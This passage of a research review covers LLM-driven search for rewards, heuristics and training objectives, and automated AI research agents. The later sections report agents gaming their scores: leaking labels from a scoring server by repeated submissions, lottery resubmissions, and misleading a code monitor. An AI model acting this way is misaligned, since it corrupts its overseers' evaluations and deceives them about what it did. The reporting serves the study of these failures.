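Luck also inflates the best score. If ten rewards were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Testing on new seeds reduces this problem, but Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten by the same scores they reported. Retesting the winner would give a fairer estimate.

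The new seeds also revealed some overfitting, meaning that a reward worked better under the conditions of the search than under other conditions. Averaged over the ten runs, the cabinet was open 36% of the time with the seed used in the search, but 15% with new seeds. This matters little to someone who needs one working policy and can keep it, but more to someone who wants to reuse the reward, for example after changing the robot.

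The same pattern appears when the system in training is a language model. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) tested 50 reward functions that the model Kimi K2 wrote for training a small language model on school mathematics problems. The study added each one to three fixed rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The fixed rewards alone scored 0.609, and the first ten generated rewards averaged 0.596, so the typical addition did not help. After five rounds of search, the best single reward reached 0.787.

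Part of that gain may be specific to the test, because Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 questions they used for the final scores. Unselected rewards can also do a lot of harm. When the team added five of the generated rewards chosen at random, the score fell to 0.047.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Selection can remove a bad reward only if the fitness function F detects the problem. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied cases where it does not. They instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The benchmark counts a success when the package reaches the target, however it gets there. Eureka's rewards achieved a 95% success rate, but the humanoid threw the package instead of pushing it.

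Lee and colleagues measured how well the behaviour matched the instruction by having GPT-4.1 rate videos on a five-point scale and converting the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. Eureka's policies scored 0.29 on the package task. On a simpler task, in which a robot arm stands a peg upright, they succeeded every time but scored only 0.46.

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds visual feedback to the search. GPT-5 divides the instruction into steps, looks at images of each trained policy, rates the policy on each step and revises the reward. In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned on the box with its torso. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing without both hands earned very little. RDA's final policies always delivered the package and scored 0.67 for following the instruction.

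Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka averaged 0.47, but RDA had a lower success rate (42% against 52%). The instruction scores need some caution. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policies a perfect 1.00 on a basketball task, although they never scored a basket and its marking scheme reserved top marks for videos in which the robot achieved every goal. Without that task, the averages are about 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka. Unlike Eureka, RDA also chose its rewards using a vision model's ratings, which gives it an advantage when another vision model does the marking. Ratings by people would be stronger evidence. The thrown package, however, is visible in the published images and does not depend on GPT-4.1's marks.

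### Safety limits that nobody states

The package instruction at least describes how the robot should move, but designers often don't state limits on force, sudden movement or distance from people. A fitness function that omits these limits can favour rewards that omit them too. For example, EvoNav's robots spent extra time in pedestrians' space.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which moved Eureka from simulation to real robots, describes how a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka's search therefore tends to favour rewards without safety terms, such as a penalty for high torque (the turning force at a joint). Adding such terms afterwards is difficult, because too large a penalty can make the robot too cautious to do the task. DrEureka instead prompts the language model from the start to write a reward that also encourages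 stable and smooth movement.

The researchers tested the resulting policies on a real four-legged robot on a five-metre track. With the plain Eureka reward, the robot did not move forward. With the DrEureka reward, it covered 4.17 metres on average, the same distance as with a human-designed reward and training set-up. Neither the Eureka policy nor this DrEureka policy had trained with domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties in the simulator to prepare a policy for the real world, so the difference in rewards most likely explains the gap. The test covered only one task, though, and measured walking rather than strain on the motors.

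Safety terms in the reward did not ensure safe behaviour. In another test, Ma and colleagues kept the DrEureka reward but had GPT-4 choose the ranges for domain randomisation without guidance on which values were workable. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors.

A direct test would train policies on rewards written with and without stated safety limits, then compare the forces and sudden movements that each policy produces. Ma and colleagues recorded torque at the real robot's hips, but they were comparing two randomisation settings under the same reward. The existing evidence supports the concern, but it doesn't show how often generated rewards omit a safety limit or how much harm the omission does.

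Research on planning suggests that stating safety constraints in the prompt helps but may not be enough. *SPOC* (2026) tested whether language models could plan a robot's actions step by step without breaking such constraints. GPT-5 mini scored 24% for compliance when the prompt stated the constraints and 0% when it left them implicit. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 4% and 0%. These figures do not give a failure rate for reward design, because writing a reward is a different task and both models are small.

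## Can language models discover search heuristics and training objectives that work generally?

Little in Eureka's cycle of writing, scoring and revising code is specific to robots. If that cycle is enough, it should work on any problem whose solutions can be scored. Ma and colleagues suggested that the approach might extend to difficult open-ended search problems. The perspective article *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes a similar approach in FunSearch, which searches for mathematical constructions and algorithms.

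Calling such a search "general" can mean that the method applies to many problems, that a heuristic it finds works on new instances of the same problem, or that the heuristic works on a different problem. Each claim needs its own evidence. Running the search separately on a hundred problems supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that any heuristic it finds would work on new instances or other problems.

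### A scoring function for packing bins

A team led by Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). One of its test problems was online bin packing, where the aim is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. The items arrive one at a time, and each must go immediately into a bin with room for it. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that can take it.

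In FunSearch, people write the whole packing program except for one scoring function. This function receives the size of the new item and a list of the space left in each bin, and it returns a number for each bin. The program then puts the item in the bin with the highest number. An evaluator, also written by people, runs the program on sample problems and measures how many bins it uses. The search starts from best fit and repeats three steps:

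1. FunSearch picks two stored functions, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one last.
2. A language model trained on code writes version 2.
3. The evaluator scores the new function. FunSearch stores it if it works and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.

FunSearch runs several separate populations of functions to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the populations and restarts each of these from a top function in a surviving one. The published results took about a million samples from the language model, compared with Eureka's 400 rewards per task. That many samples are practical because testing a packing function does not require training a policy.

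One evolved function was for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. It looks only at how much space the item would leave in the bin:

| Space left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and two open bins have 75 and 90 units left. Best fit puts the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15 that no later item can fill. The evolved function scores the first bin 0.97 and the second 0.99, so the item goes in the second and leaves 30 units, enough for another small item.

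Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured the percentage of extra bins each heuristic used beyond a theoretical minimum. On the benchmark with the fewest items, FunSearch used 5.30% extra bins and best fit used 5.81%. On the benchmark with the most items, FunSearch used 2.47% and best fit used 4.94%, although the search was run only on small problems. For item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution (here a bell-like curve centred on about 40), a separately evolved function used 0.03% extra bins on 100,000 items, while best fit used 3.79%. These results show that an evolved heuristic can work on new and much larger instances, as long as the item sizes follow the same distribution.

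FunSearch also found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. Only four of 140 runs found it, whereas every bin-packing run beat the baseline. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a part of the program that can evolve separately.

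### Written ideas, reflections and whole codebases

Later systems need far fewer samples. In *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), known as EoH, the language model writes a short description of each idea along with the code, and the search evolves both. Its best bin-packing function for the Weibull problem looks quite different from the table above. For an item of size s and a bin with d units left after adding it, the main part of the score is:

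> (s + d) ÷ ((eᵈ + 0.7) × eᵈ) + s × √d ÷ (s + d)

The first term is large only when the item fits almost exactly. The second is highest when d equals s, which leaves room for another item of the same size. For an item of size 40 and bins of capacity 100, the formula gives 23.5 for an exact fit, 3.0 when 20 units are left and 3.1 for a new bin, so the item goes into a new bin rather than one where it would leave a gap of 20. Two searches with different designs found much the same strategy, which is to fill a bin almost completely or leave a useful amount of room.

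ReEvo, another system from 2024, adds reflection, drawing lessons from how programs perform to guide later revisions (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026, *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*). This resembles Eureka's reward reflection, except that the language model writes the reflection itself. *Latent Heuristic Search* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) describes ReEvo's feedback as an explicit way to steer the search towards more effective heuristics.

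AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves entire codebases rather than a single function. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) credit it with state-of-the-art results in matrix multiplication, open mathematical problems and Google's own computing infrastructure, though it has also found loopholes in its evaluators. Because AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, outside researchers often test ShinkaEvolve instead, an open-source system from Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to call. Huang and colleagues report that it matched AlphaEvolve's result on a circle-packing problem with orders of magnitude fewer evaluations.

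The method has spread widely. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Algorithm Design* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 180 papers on optimisation, machine learning, industry and science, although many use language models in other ways, such as predicting how well a solution will score. In *EVIL Baseline*, an evolutionary search produced short programs for three scientific tasks, including filling gaps in time series. The programs were competitive with leading deep learning models, and the search took minutes and cost less than a dollar. This is good evidence that the method applies to many problems, but a survey of published papers reveals little about how often it fails.

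### New instances of the same problem

Most earlier tests of the bin-packing heuristics used problems that resembled their training problems. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five of the heuristics with five traditional rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, the FunSearch function in the table above came second, and the main EoH function came eighth. FunSearch's Weibull function came last on every dataset. On average, it used 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with about 6% more for best fit. However, it had come within 1% of the minimum on large problems of the kind it was evolved for.

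Sim and colleagues retuned the constants in the code of four of the heuristics on the original kind of problem. This changed performance across all the datasets by 2.5% at most, so the constants were not the main cause. The heuristics did transfer somewhat to related distributions. For example, the best heuristic on a dataset with a different Weibull distribution came from a version of EoH that evolved code without written ideas.

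*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the evolved heuristics work well when there are many items and few small ones. The heuristics avoid leaving small gaps, which is less useful when small items could fill them. They also save room for later items, but a short sequence may end before those items fill it. With fewer than 90 items, the function in the table does worse than best fit.

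Herrmann and Pallez reduced the strategy to a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If some bin would have at most about a units left, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least b units left.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule beat the function in the table by 0.71% on the problem that function was evolved for. A version for the Weibull problem beat FunSearch's function by 0.12%. Herrmann and Pallez chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, which took minutes on a laptop, and the rule beat every evolved heuristic they tested. With fixed thresholds, it would be about as specialised as the evolved code. So the idea carried over to new distributions even though the programs that contained it mostly did not. Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing that a rule better than best fit existed may have helped them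 find theirs. They also found no earlier work on these distributions, so beating best fit on them may not have been very hard.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to search over ideas and write code only to test them. Suppose a search returns the heuristic that does best on n training instances, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. On new instances from the same distribution, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by no more than:

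> √(I ÷ 2n)

I is the amount of information the choice of heuristic carries about the training instances. FunSearch evolved its Weibull function on only five instances, so n is 5, and even an I of 1 allows a gap of 0.32. A short idea can carry less of this information than a detailed program, which lowers I, but it may also leave out details that matter. Nguyen and colleagues report that searching over ideas improves generalisation and transfer. Their bound does not cover a change of distribution, and the bin-packing heuristics failed under such a change.

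### New problems

In *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (October 2026), Xie, Zhou and colleagues directly tested whether heuristics transfer to problems they were not designed for. They used two families of problems, delivery routing and factory scheduling, each with a basic problem and four optional constraints. In routing, for example, customers may accept deliveries only at certain times, or each route may have a maximum length. Turning the constraints on and off gives 16 variants of each basic problem.

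The search used data only from the four variants with a single constraint. The researchers then applied the finished heuristics, unchanged, to the basic problem and the 11 variants that combine constraints. Their own system, MECo, first evolves a population of heuristics for each constraint. It then repeatedly merges two populations and has the language model write heuristics for the combined constraints, which it still scores on the original four datasets. It finally keeps four heuristics with different strengths.

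The table gives average route distance and average time to finish all jobs, so lower is better. The simple rules are to visit the nearest permitted customer and to choose the operation that will finish first.

| Method | Routing, training variants | Routing, new variants | Scheduling, training variants | Scheduling, new variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 23.04 | 23.69 | 1,301 | 1,549 |
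| EoH | 22.14 | 23.49 | 1,247 | 1,540 |
| MECo | 21.60 | 22.11 | 1,211 | 1,474 |

EoH's heuristics beat the simple rule by about 4% in both families on the training variants, but by less than 1% on the new ones. MECo's heuristics still beat it by about 7% in routing and 5% in scheduling on the new variants. Heuristics can therefore transfer to new variants, but this seems to depend on designing the search for transfer.

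The comparison somewhat favours the evolved heuristics. Xie and colleagues ran all four of a method's heuristics on each new variant and counted only the best, while each simple rule had one attempt. A user would also have to test all four. The new problems were similar to the old ones and built from the same constraints, and a separate part of the program blocked any move that broke a constraint. The results support transfer within a family of problems, but they don't show that a routing heuristic would help with scheduling.

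### Losses and learning rules for other models

The same kind of search can produce the objectives used to train AI models. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 searched for a loss function for training chatbots on human preferences. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. The key quantity, ρ, measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one:

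> ρ = log(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a fixed copy, made before this stage, gives to the same answer. A standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β is a constant. This loss falls steadily as ρ rises.

GPT-4 saw existing losses and their results, then proposed a new one in code. After some automatic checks, the researchers' program used the loss to train a model with seven billion parameters. The fitness function was the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten. GPT-4 saw the score and proposed another loss. After about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues picked out one they called DiscoPOP:

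> loss = (1 − w) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w × exp(−βρ), where w = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βρ ÷ τ))

The weight w shifts the loss from the DPO formula to an exponential one as ρ rises, and the constant τ sets how abruptly this happens. Unlike the usual hand-designed losses, DiscoPOP is not convex, so its curve does not have a simple bowl shape. If τ is 0.05, for example, the loss rises from 0.79 at βρ = −0.1 to 0.87 at βρ = 0.1. Within that range, reducing the loss moves the model back towards the rejected answer, which a designer would be unlikely to intend.

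Lu and colleagues then tested the losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a different set of prompts. GPT-4 again marked the trained model's answers, this time by comparing them with its own. The adjusted win rate corrects for a bias towards long answers.

| Loss | MT-Bench score | Win rate against GPT-4 | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.89 | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| DPO, publicly released model | 7.81 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
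| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| Discovered loss with the best MT-Bench score | 7.98 | 10.7% | 11.4% |

DiscoPOP beat the researchers' own DPO model on both win rates, though the gain in the first is only about 1.4 standard errors. On the adjusted rate it was level with the public DPO model. The loss that scored highest in the search did worse than DPO on the new prompts, so a high search score did not guarantee good results elsewhere. Lu and colleagues also report that DiscoPOP matched or beat existing methods on summarising forum posts and on controlling the sentiment of generated text. This is evidence that a discovered objective can work on new tasks. However, the researchers singled out DiscoPOP partly because it did well on these held-out tests, so those results may somewhat overstate how well it works. Human ratings would be a useful check, since GPT-4 both wrote the losses and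 marked both sets of conversations.

ShinkaEvolve searched for a more specialised objective, a load-balancing loss for mixture-of-experts models. These models send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, and the loss penalises uneven use of the sub-networks.

An even broader target is the update rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its policy. In March 2026, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson extended REvolve from rewards to update rules in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. To encourage unfamiliar designs, they barred the language model from using several standard techniques, such as learning from the agent's own predictions of future reward. They used each candidate rule to train agents on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot run.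 Each task was run with five random seeds, for a total of 25 training runs per candidate. Each search had ten rounds, and one round took about 30 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

Fitness was the average normalised result over the five tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rules from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69, and those from Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.37 to 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues found that, after further tuning, the best rules were competitive with standard algorithms such as PPO. Because one rule had to work on all five tasks, the search selected for breadth, unlike the bin-packing searches. But the tasks are small, and fitness is based on the best policy from any point in training, so a rule could score well even if its policies later got worse.

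### How much does the search contribute?

The success of these systems does not show which part is responsible. Huang and colleagues studied six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, tracing the code each one wrote back to parts of its prompt. The example program and the instruction to refine it or write something new usually had the most influence. The example's score had the least influence in all six models. In such a system, the score mainly determines which programs survive and has little effect on what the model writes next. This fits with Eureka's weaker results without reward reflection.

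Huang and colleagues then built a deliberately simple search that keeps one current best program and asks the model to change it. The search starts from well-known algorithms and returns to them from time to time. They compared it with six other systems, including EoH, ReEvo and ShinkaEvolve, on 47 optimisation problems with three language models. For 23 of the problems, the search started from the best known algorithms for that problem, and for the other 24 it started from the same five algorithms. It had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. The other systems started from a basic random search, so the comparison shows the value of good starting code more than any weakness in their search methods. The search also produced a separate algorithm for each problem, so the result is about how generally the method works, not how generally the algorithms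 do.

Even the starting code may be unnecessary. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2025), Gideoni, Tang and colleagues asked a language model for many independent programs for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, then kept the best. This method matched AlphaEvolve on two problems and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

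A larger follow-up, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), gave each method the same basic prompts and a $20 budget per problem. Independent sampling now matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second baseline, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat it on six. Neither baseline used scores to decide what the model saw. Both also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that involved writing heuristics for hard optimisation problems.

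Changing the problem made more difference than changing the search. The goal of one of the nine problems was to find the lowest possible bound in a mathematical inequality. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also made a difference. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three out of three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, and in one out of three with a plain prompt.

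These experiments are limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. AlphaEvolve was also far ahead on one problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. It found 593, while the baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a search has to build on earlier work to do well on this kind of problem. But more money does not always favour the complex system. They cite a 2026 study that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proving open mathematical theorems and found a very simple search competitive with AlphaEvolve. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had given theorem proving as an example of a problem outside FunSearch's scope.

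The evidence that the method applies to many problems therefore holds up, and a simple version often works as well as a complex one. But how widely it applies depends heavily on people, who choose the score, the form of the solutions and the advice in the prompt. Searching more can also mislead when the score is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. The winning procedures were more than ten percentage points less accurate on new questions than on the questions used to select them. A hand-written procedure, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost about five points and did better on the new questions than any of the systems' designs.

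## How much of the loop already runs without people?

In the searches for heuristics and loss functions, people chose the score and the form of the solutions, and programs tested thousands of candidates. Splitting such a process into separate decisions helps show how much of it runs without people. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has split AI research as a whole into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. An optimisation loop is simpler. Seven decisions cover most of it, and GPT-4 makes two of them in Eureka.

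| Decision | Who makes it in Eureka |
|---|---|
| Choose the goal | People |
| Write the objective used in training | GPT-4 |
| Write the evaluator | People, through the benchmark |
| Propose changes | GPT-4 |
| Run the tests | A fixed program |
| Accept or reject results | A fixed rule that keeps the highest score |
| Stop | People, who set five rounds in advance |

In an autonomous loop, a model proposes a change, tests it, reads the result and chooses the next change without human approval at each step. Eureka roughly fits this description, although a fixed program, not the model, runs the tests and picks the winner. Several systems from 2026 hand more of these steps to agents, meaning language models that can run code and use other tools over many steps. An agent can therefore choose an experiment, investigate why it failed and drop the idea.

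### Improving the code that trains a model

A small and popular example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, and each version trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor. The score is the trained model's error on text it has not seen, measured in bits per byte (the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better). This allows at most 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. Karpathy set the metric and the time limit, and the agent decides what to change.

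Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that several dozen other people took up the task, working together with hundreds of their agents to improve the code. Recursive, a company working on self-improving AI, then ran its own system from the same starting point. Before comparing the results, it removed minor reward hacks from the community's best solution and retested it with ten random seeds, which gave 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's solution reached 0.9109 and combined many changes, including auxiliary losses, which are extra terms in the quantity that training minimises. The agents were therefore rewriting part of the training objective, while the evaluator stayed fixed.

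Recursive also started its system from a much weaker program, which the system improved from 1.059 to 0.9344. The company notes that the underlying models may already have learned many published techniques, so this result is better evidence that the system can combine ideas than that it can invent them. On two other benchmarks, the system cut the time needed to train a small model from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, and raised the average score of code for graphics processors from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated best possible.

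Recursive's system automates some of the work of deciding which results to accept. It checks each apparent improvement for reward hacking and luck before treating it as progress, whereas a simpler loop relies on the raw score. The company chose benchmarks that make these checks relatively easy, with clear metrics, little random variation and evaluators that it could harden against exploits.

### Nine agents on one research problem

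Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. It stands in for a future when people must supervise systems more capable than they are. In the experiments, which Anthropic ran in 2026, the weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Both had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and the teacher's labels were often wrong.

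The fitness function was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

> PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the comparisons right and a student trained on correct labels would get 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 75% then has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but could post findings to a shared forum and copy the others' code.

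The comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so test scores guided their search. The best score from such a search tends to be too high, as with the best of ten LEARN-Opt runs, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

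One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, includes an objective that the agents wrote themselves. The student compares each pair of answers twice, in both orders. Let p be the probability it gives to the first-listed answer being better in the original order, and q the same probability after the swap. If the student is consistent, q equals 1 − p. The method makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that raise the average of:

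> (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 0.8. A student that favours whichever answer comes first, with p and q both at 0.9, scores 0.16.

But a student with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9 also scores 0.8, so the formula gives the same score to a confidently wrong student as to a confidently right one. The method first trains the student on the teacher's labels, which should usually start it leaning towards the correct answers. The agents wrote this proxy, but the researchers had chosen PGR, the metric that determined how the whole method ranked.

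People also chose the models, the data and the starting directions. When each agent began with a different, loosely described direction, the group improved faster and reached a higher PGR than when all nine began without one. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions.

Beyond that, more human control seemed to make the agents perform worse. In early trials, a fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, code, test, analyse) gave worse results than no fixed sequence, because it led agents to run full experiments before they had tried the idea in a small test. Agents also did much worse when given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these trials at full scale.

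### How the agents exploited the score

The researchers had tried to make cheating hard. They removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, and balanced the coding data so that a problem's difficulty gave no clue to whether a solution was right. The agents still found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was usually correct, so it could mark solutions without learning anything from the teacher.
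- On coding problems, an agent grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- Agents also wrote unit tests for the coding solutions and ran them, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
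- Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server.

The last exploit requires only the score. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions. An agent submits its predictions, changes one answer and submits again. Accuracy rises or falls by 0.1 percentage points, and the direction reveals the correct label. The agents estimated which five predictions were most uncertain and extracted the labels for those.

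Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same exploits. Patching the environment led to new exploits.

Researchers often look for shortcuts by testing a method on data from a different source or of a different difficulty. This safeguard also failed on the mathematics and coding problems, where methods that relied on shortcuts passed because the harder problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore ran their main search on the chat comparisons, which were the hardest to exploit, and kept mathematics and coding for testing whether finished ideas transferred.

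### Do the discoveries work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat comparisons to mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The best-scoring idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The method combines the teacher's label with the student's prediction to estimate which label is right. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, but in production the best version improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's predictions on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their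 way of getting those predictions was too simple, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B with no reasoning first.

The production trial is important despite giving only one result, because the purpose of this research is to improve large models. A method found on a four-billion-parameter model may depend on features of that model or its data, just as the evolved bin-packing rules depended on the item sizes.

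### Adding a monitor to the loop

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tightened the evaluator and had a model help police it. They asked agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

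People chose three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated c, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. With k benchmarks, the fitness function is the geometric mean:

> fitness = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This scoring rule makes it harder to score well by exploiting one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

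Before a method could run, a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked that its code did not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected the method if the two differed materially.

The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This result is stronger evidence than the original search provided, because the agents could not tune their methods to that benchmark.

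The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers proposed any. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. Human directions had helped in the weak-to-strong experiments, but there each agent had a different direction and none began with the kind of shared literature survey used in the new experiments. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help in the new experiments either.

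The researchers also scanned the record of every attempt for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about what a method did. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one case reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it repeated a method that already worked.

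The 2.4% includes only cheating that the scan detected. The same model proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed exploits it did not recognise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. The search used the same audit to choose the best solution, so the 65% is probably too high. The audit also did not cover other kinds of bad behaviour.

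### Models that build training environments

A training environment for reinforcement learning consists of a task, a setting in which a model attempts it, and an evaluator that scores the attempt. A model can build one or all of these parts in place of people.

In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model adjusts the tasks it will train on next. The model, Qwen3-4B, learns to solve puzzles in which several pieces must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. A program generates the puzzles from three settings for each of eight grid sizes: the share of puzzles of that size, the density of holes, and how often a piece has to wait for another. After each round of training, the model reads a breakdown of its failures and proposes new values for all 24 settings. The program checks that the values are allowed and generates 4,000 new puzzles.

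The table gives the share of valid solutions on larger puzzles than the model trained on, since all the training puzzles had two pieces.

| Training | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Randomly chosen settings | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Settings chosen by the model | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |

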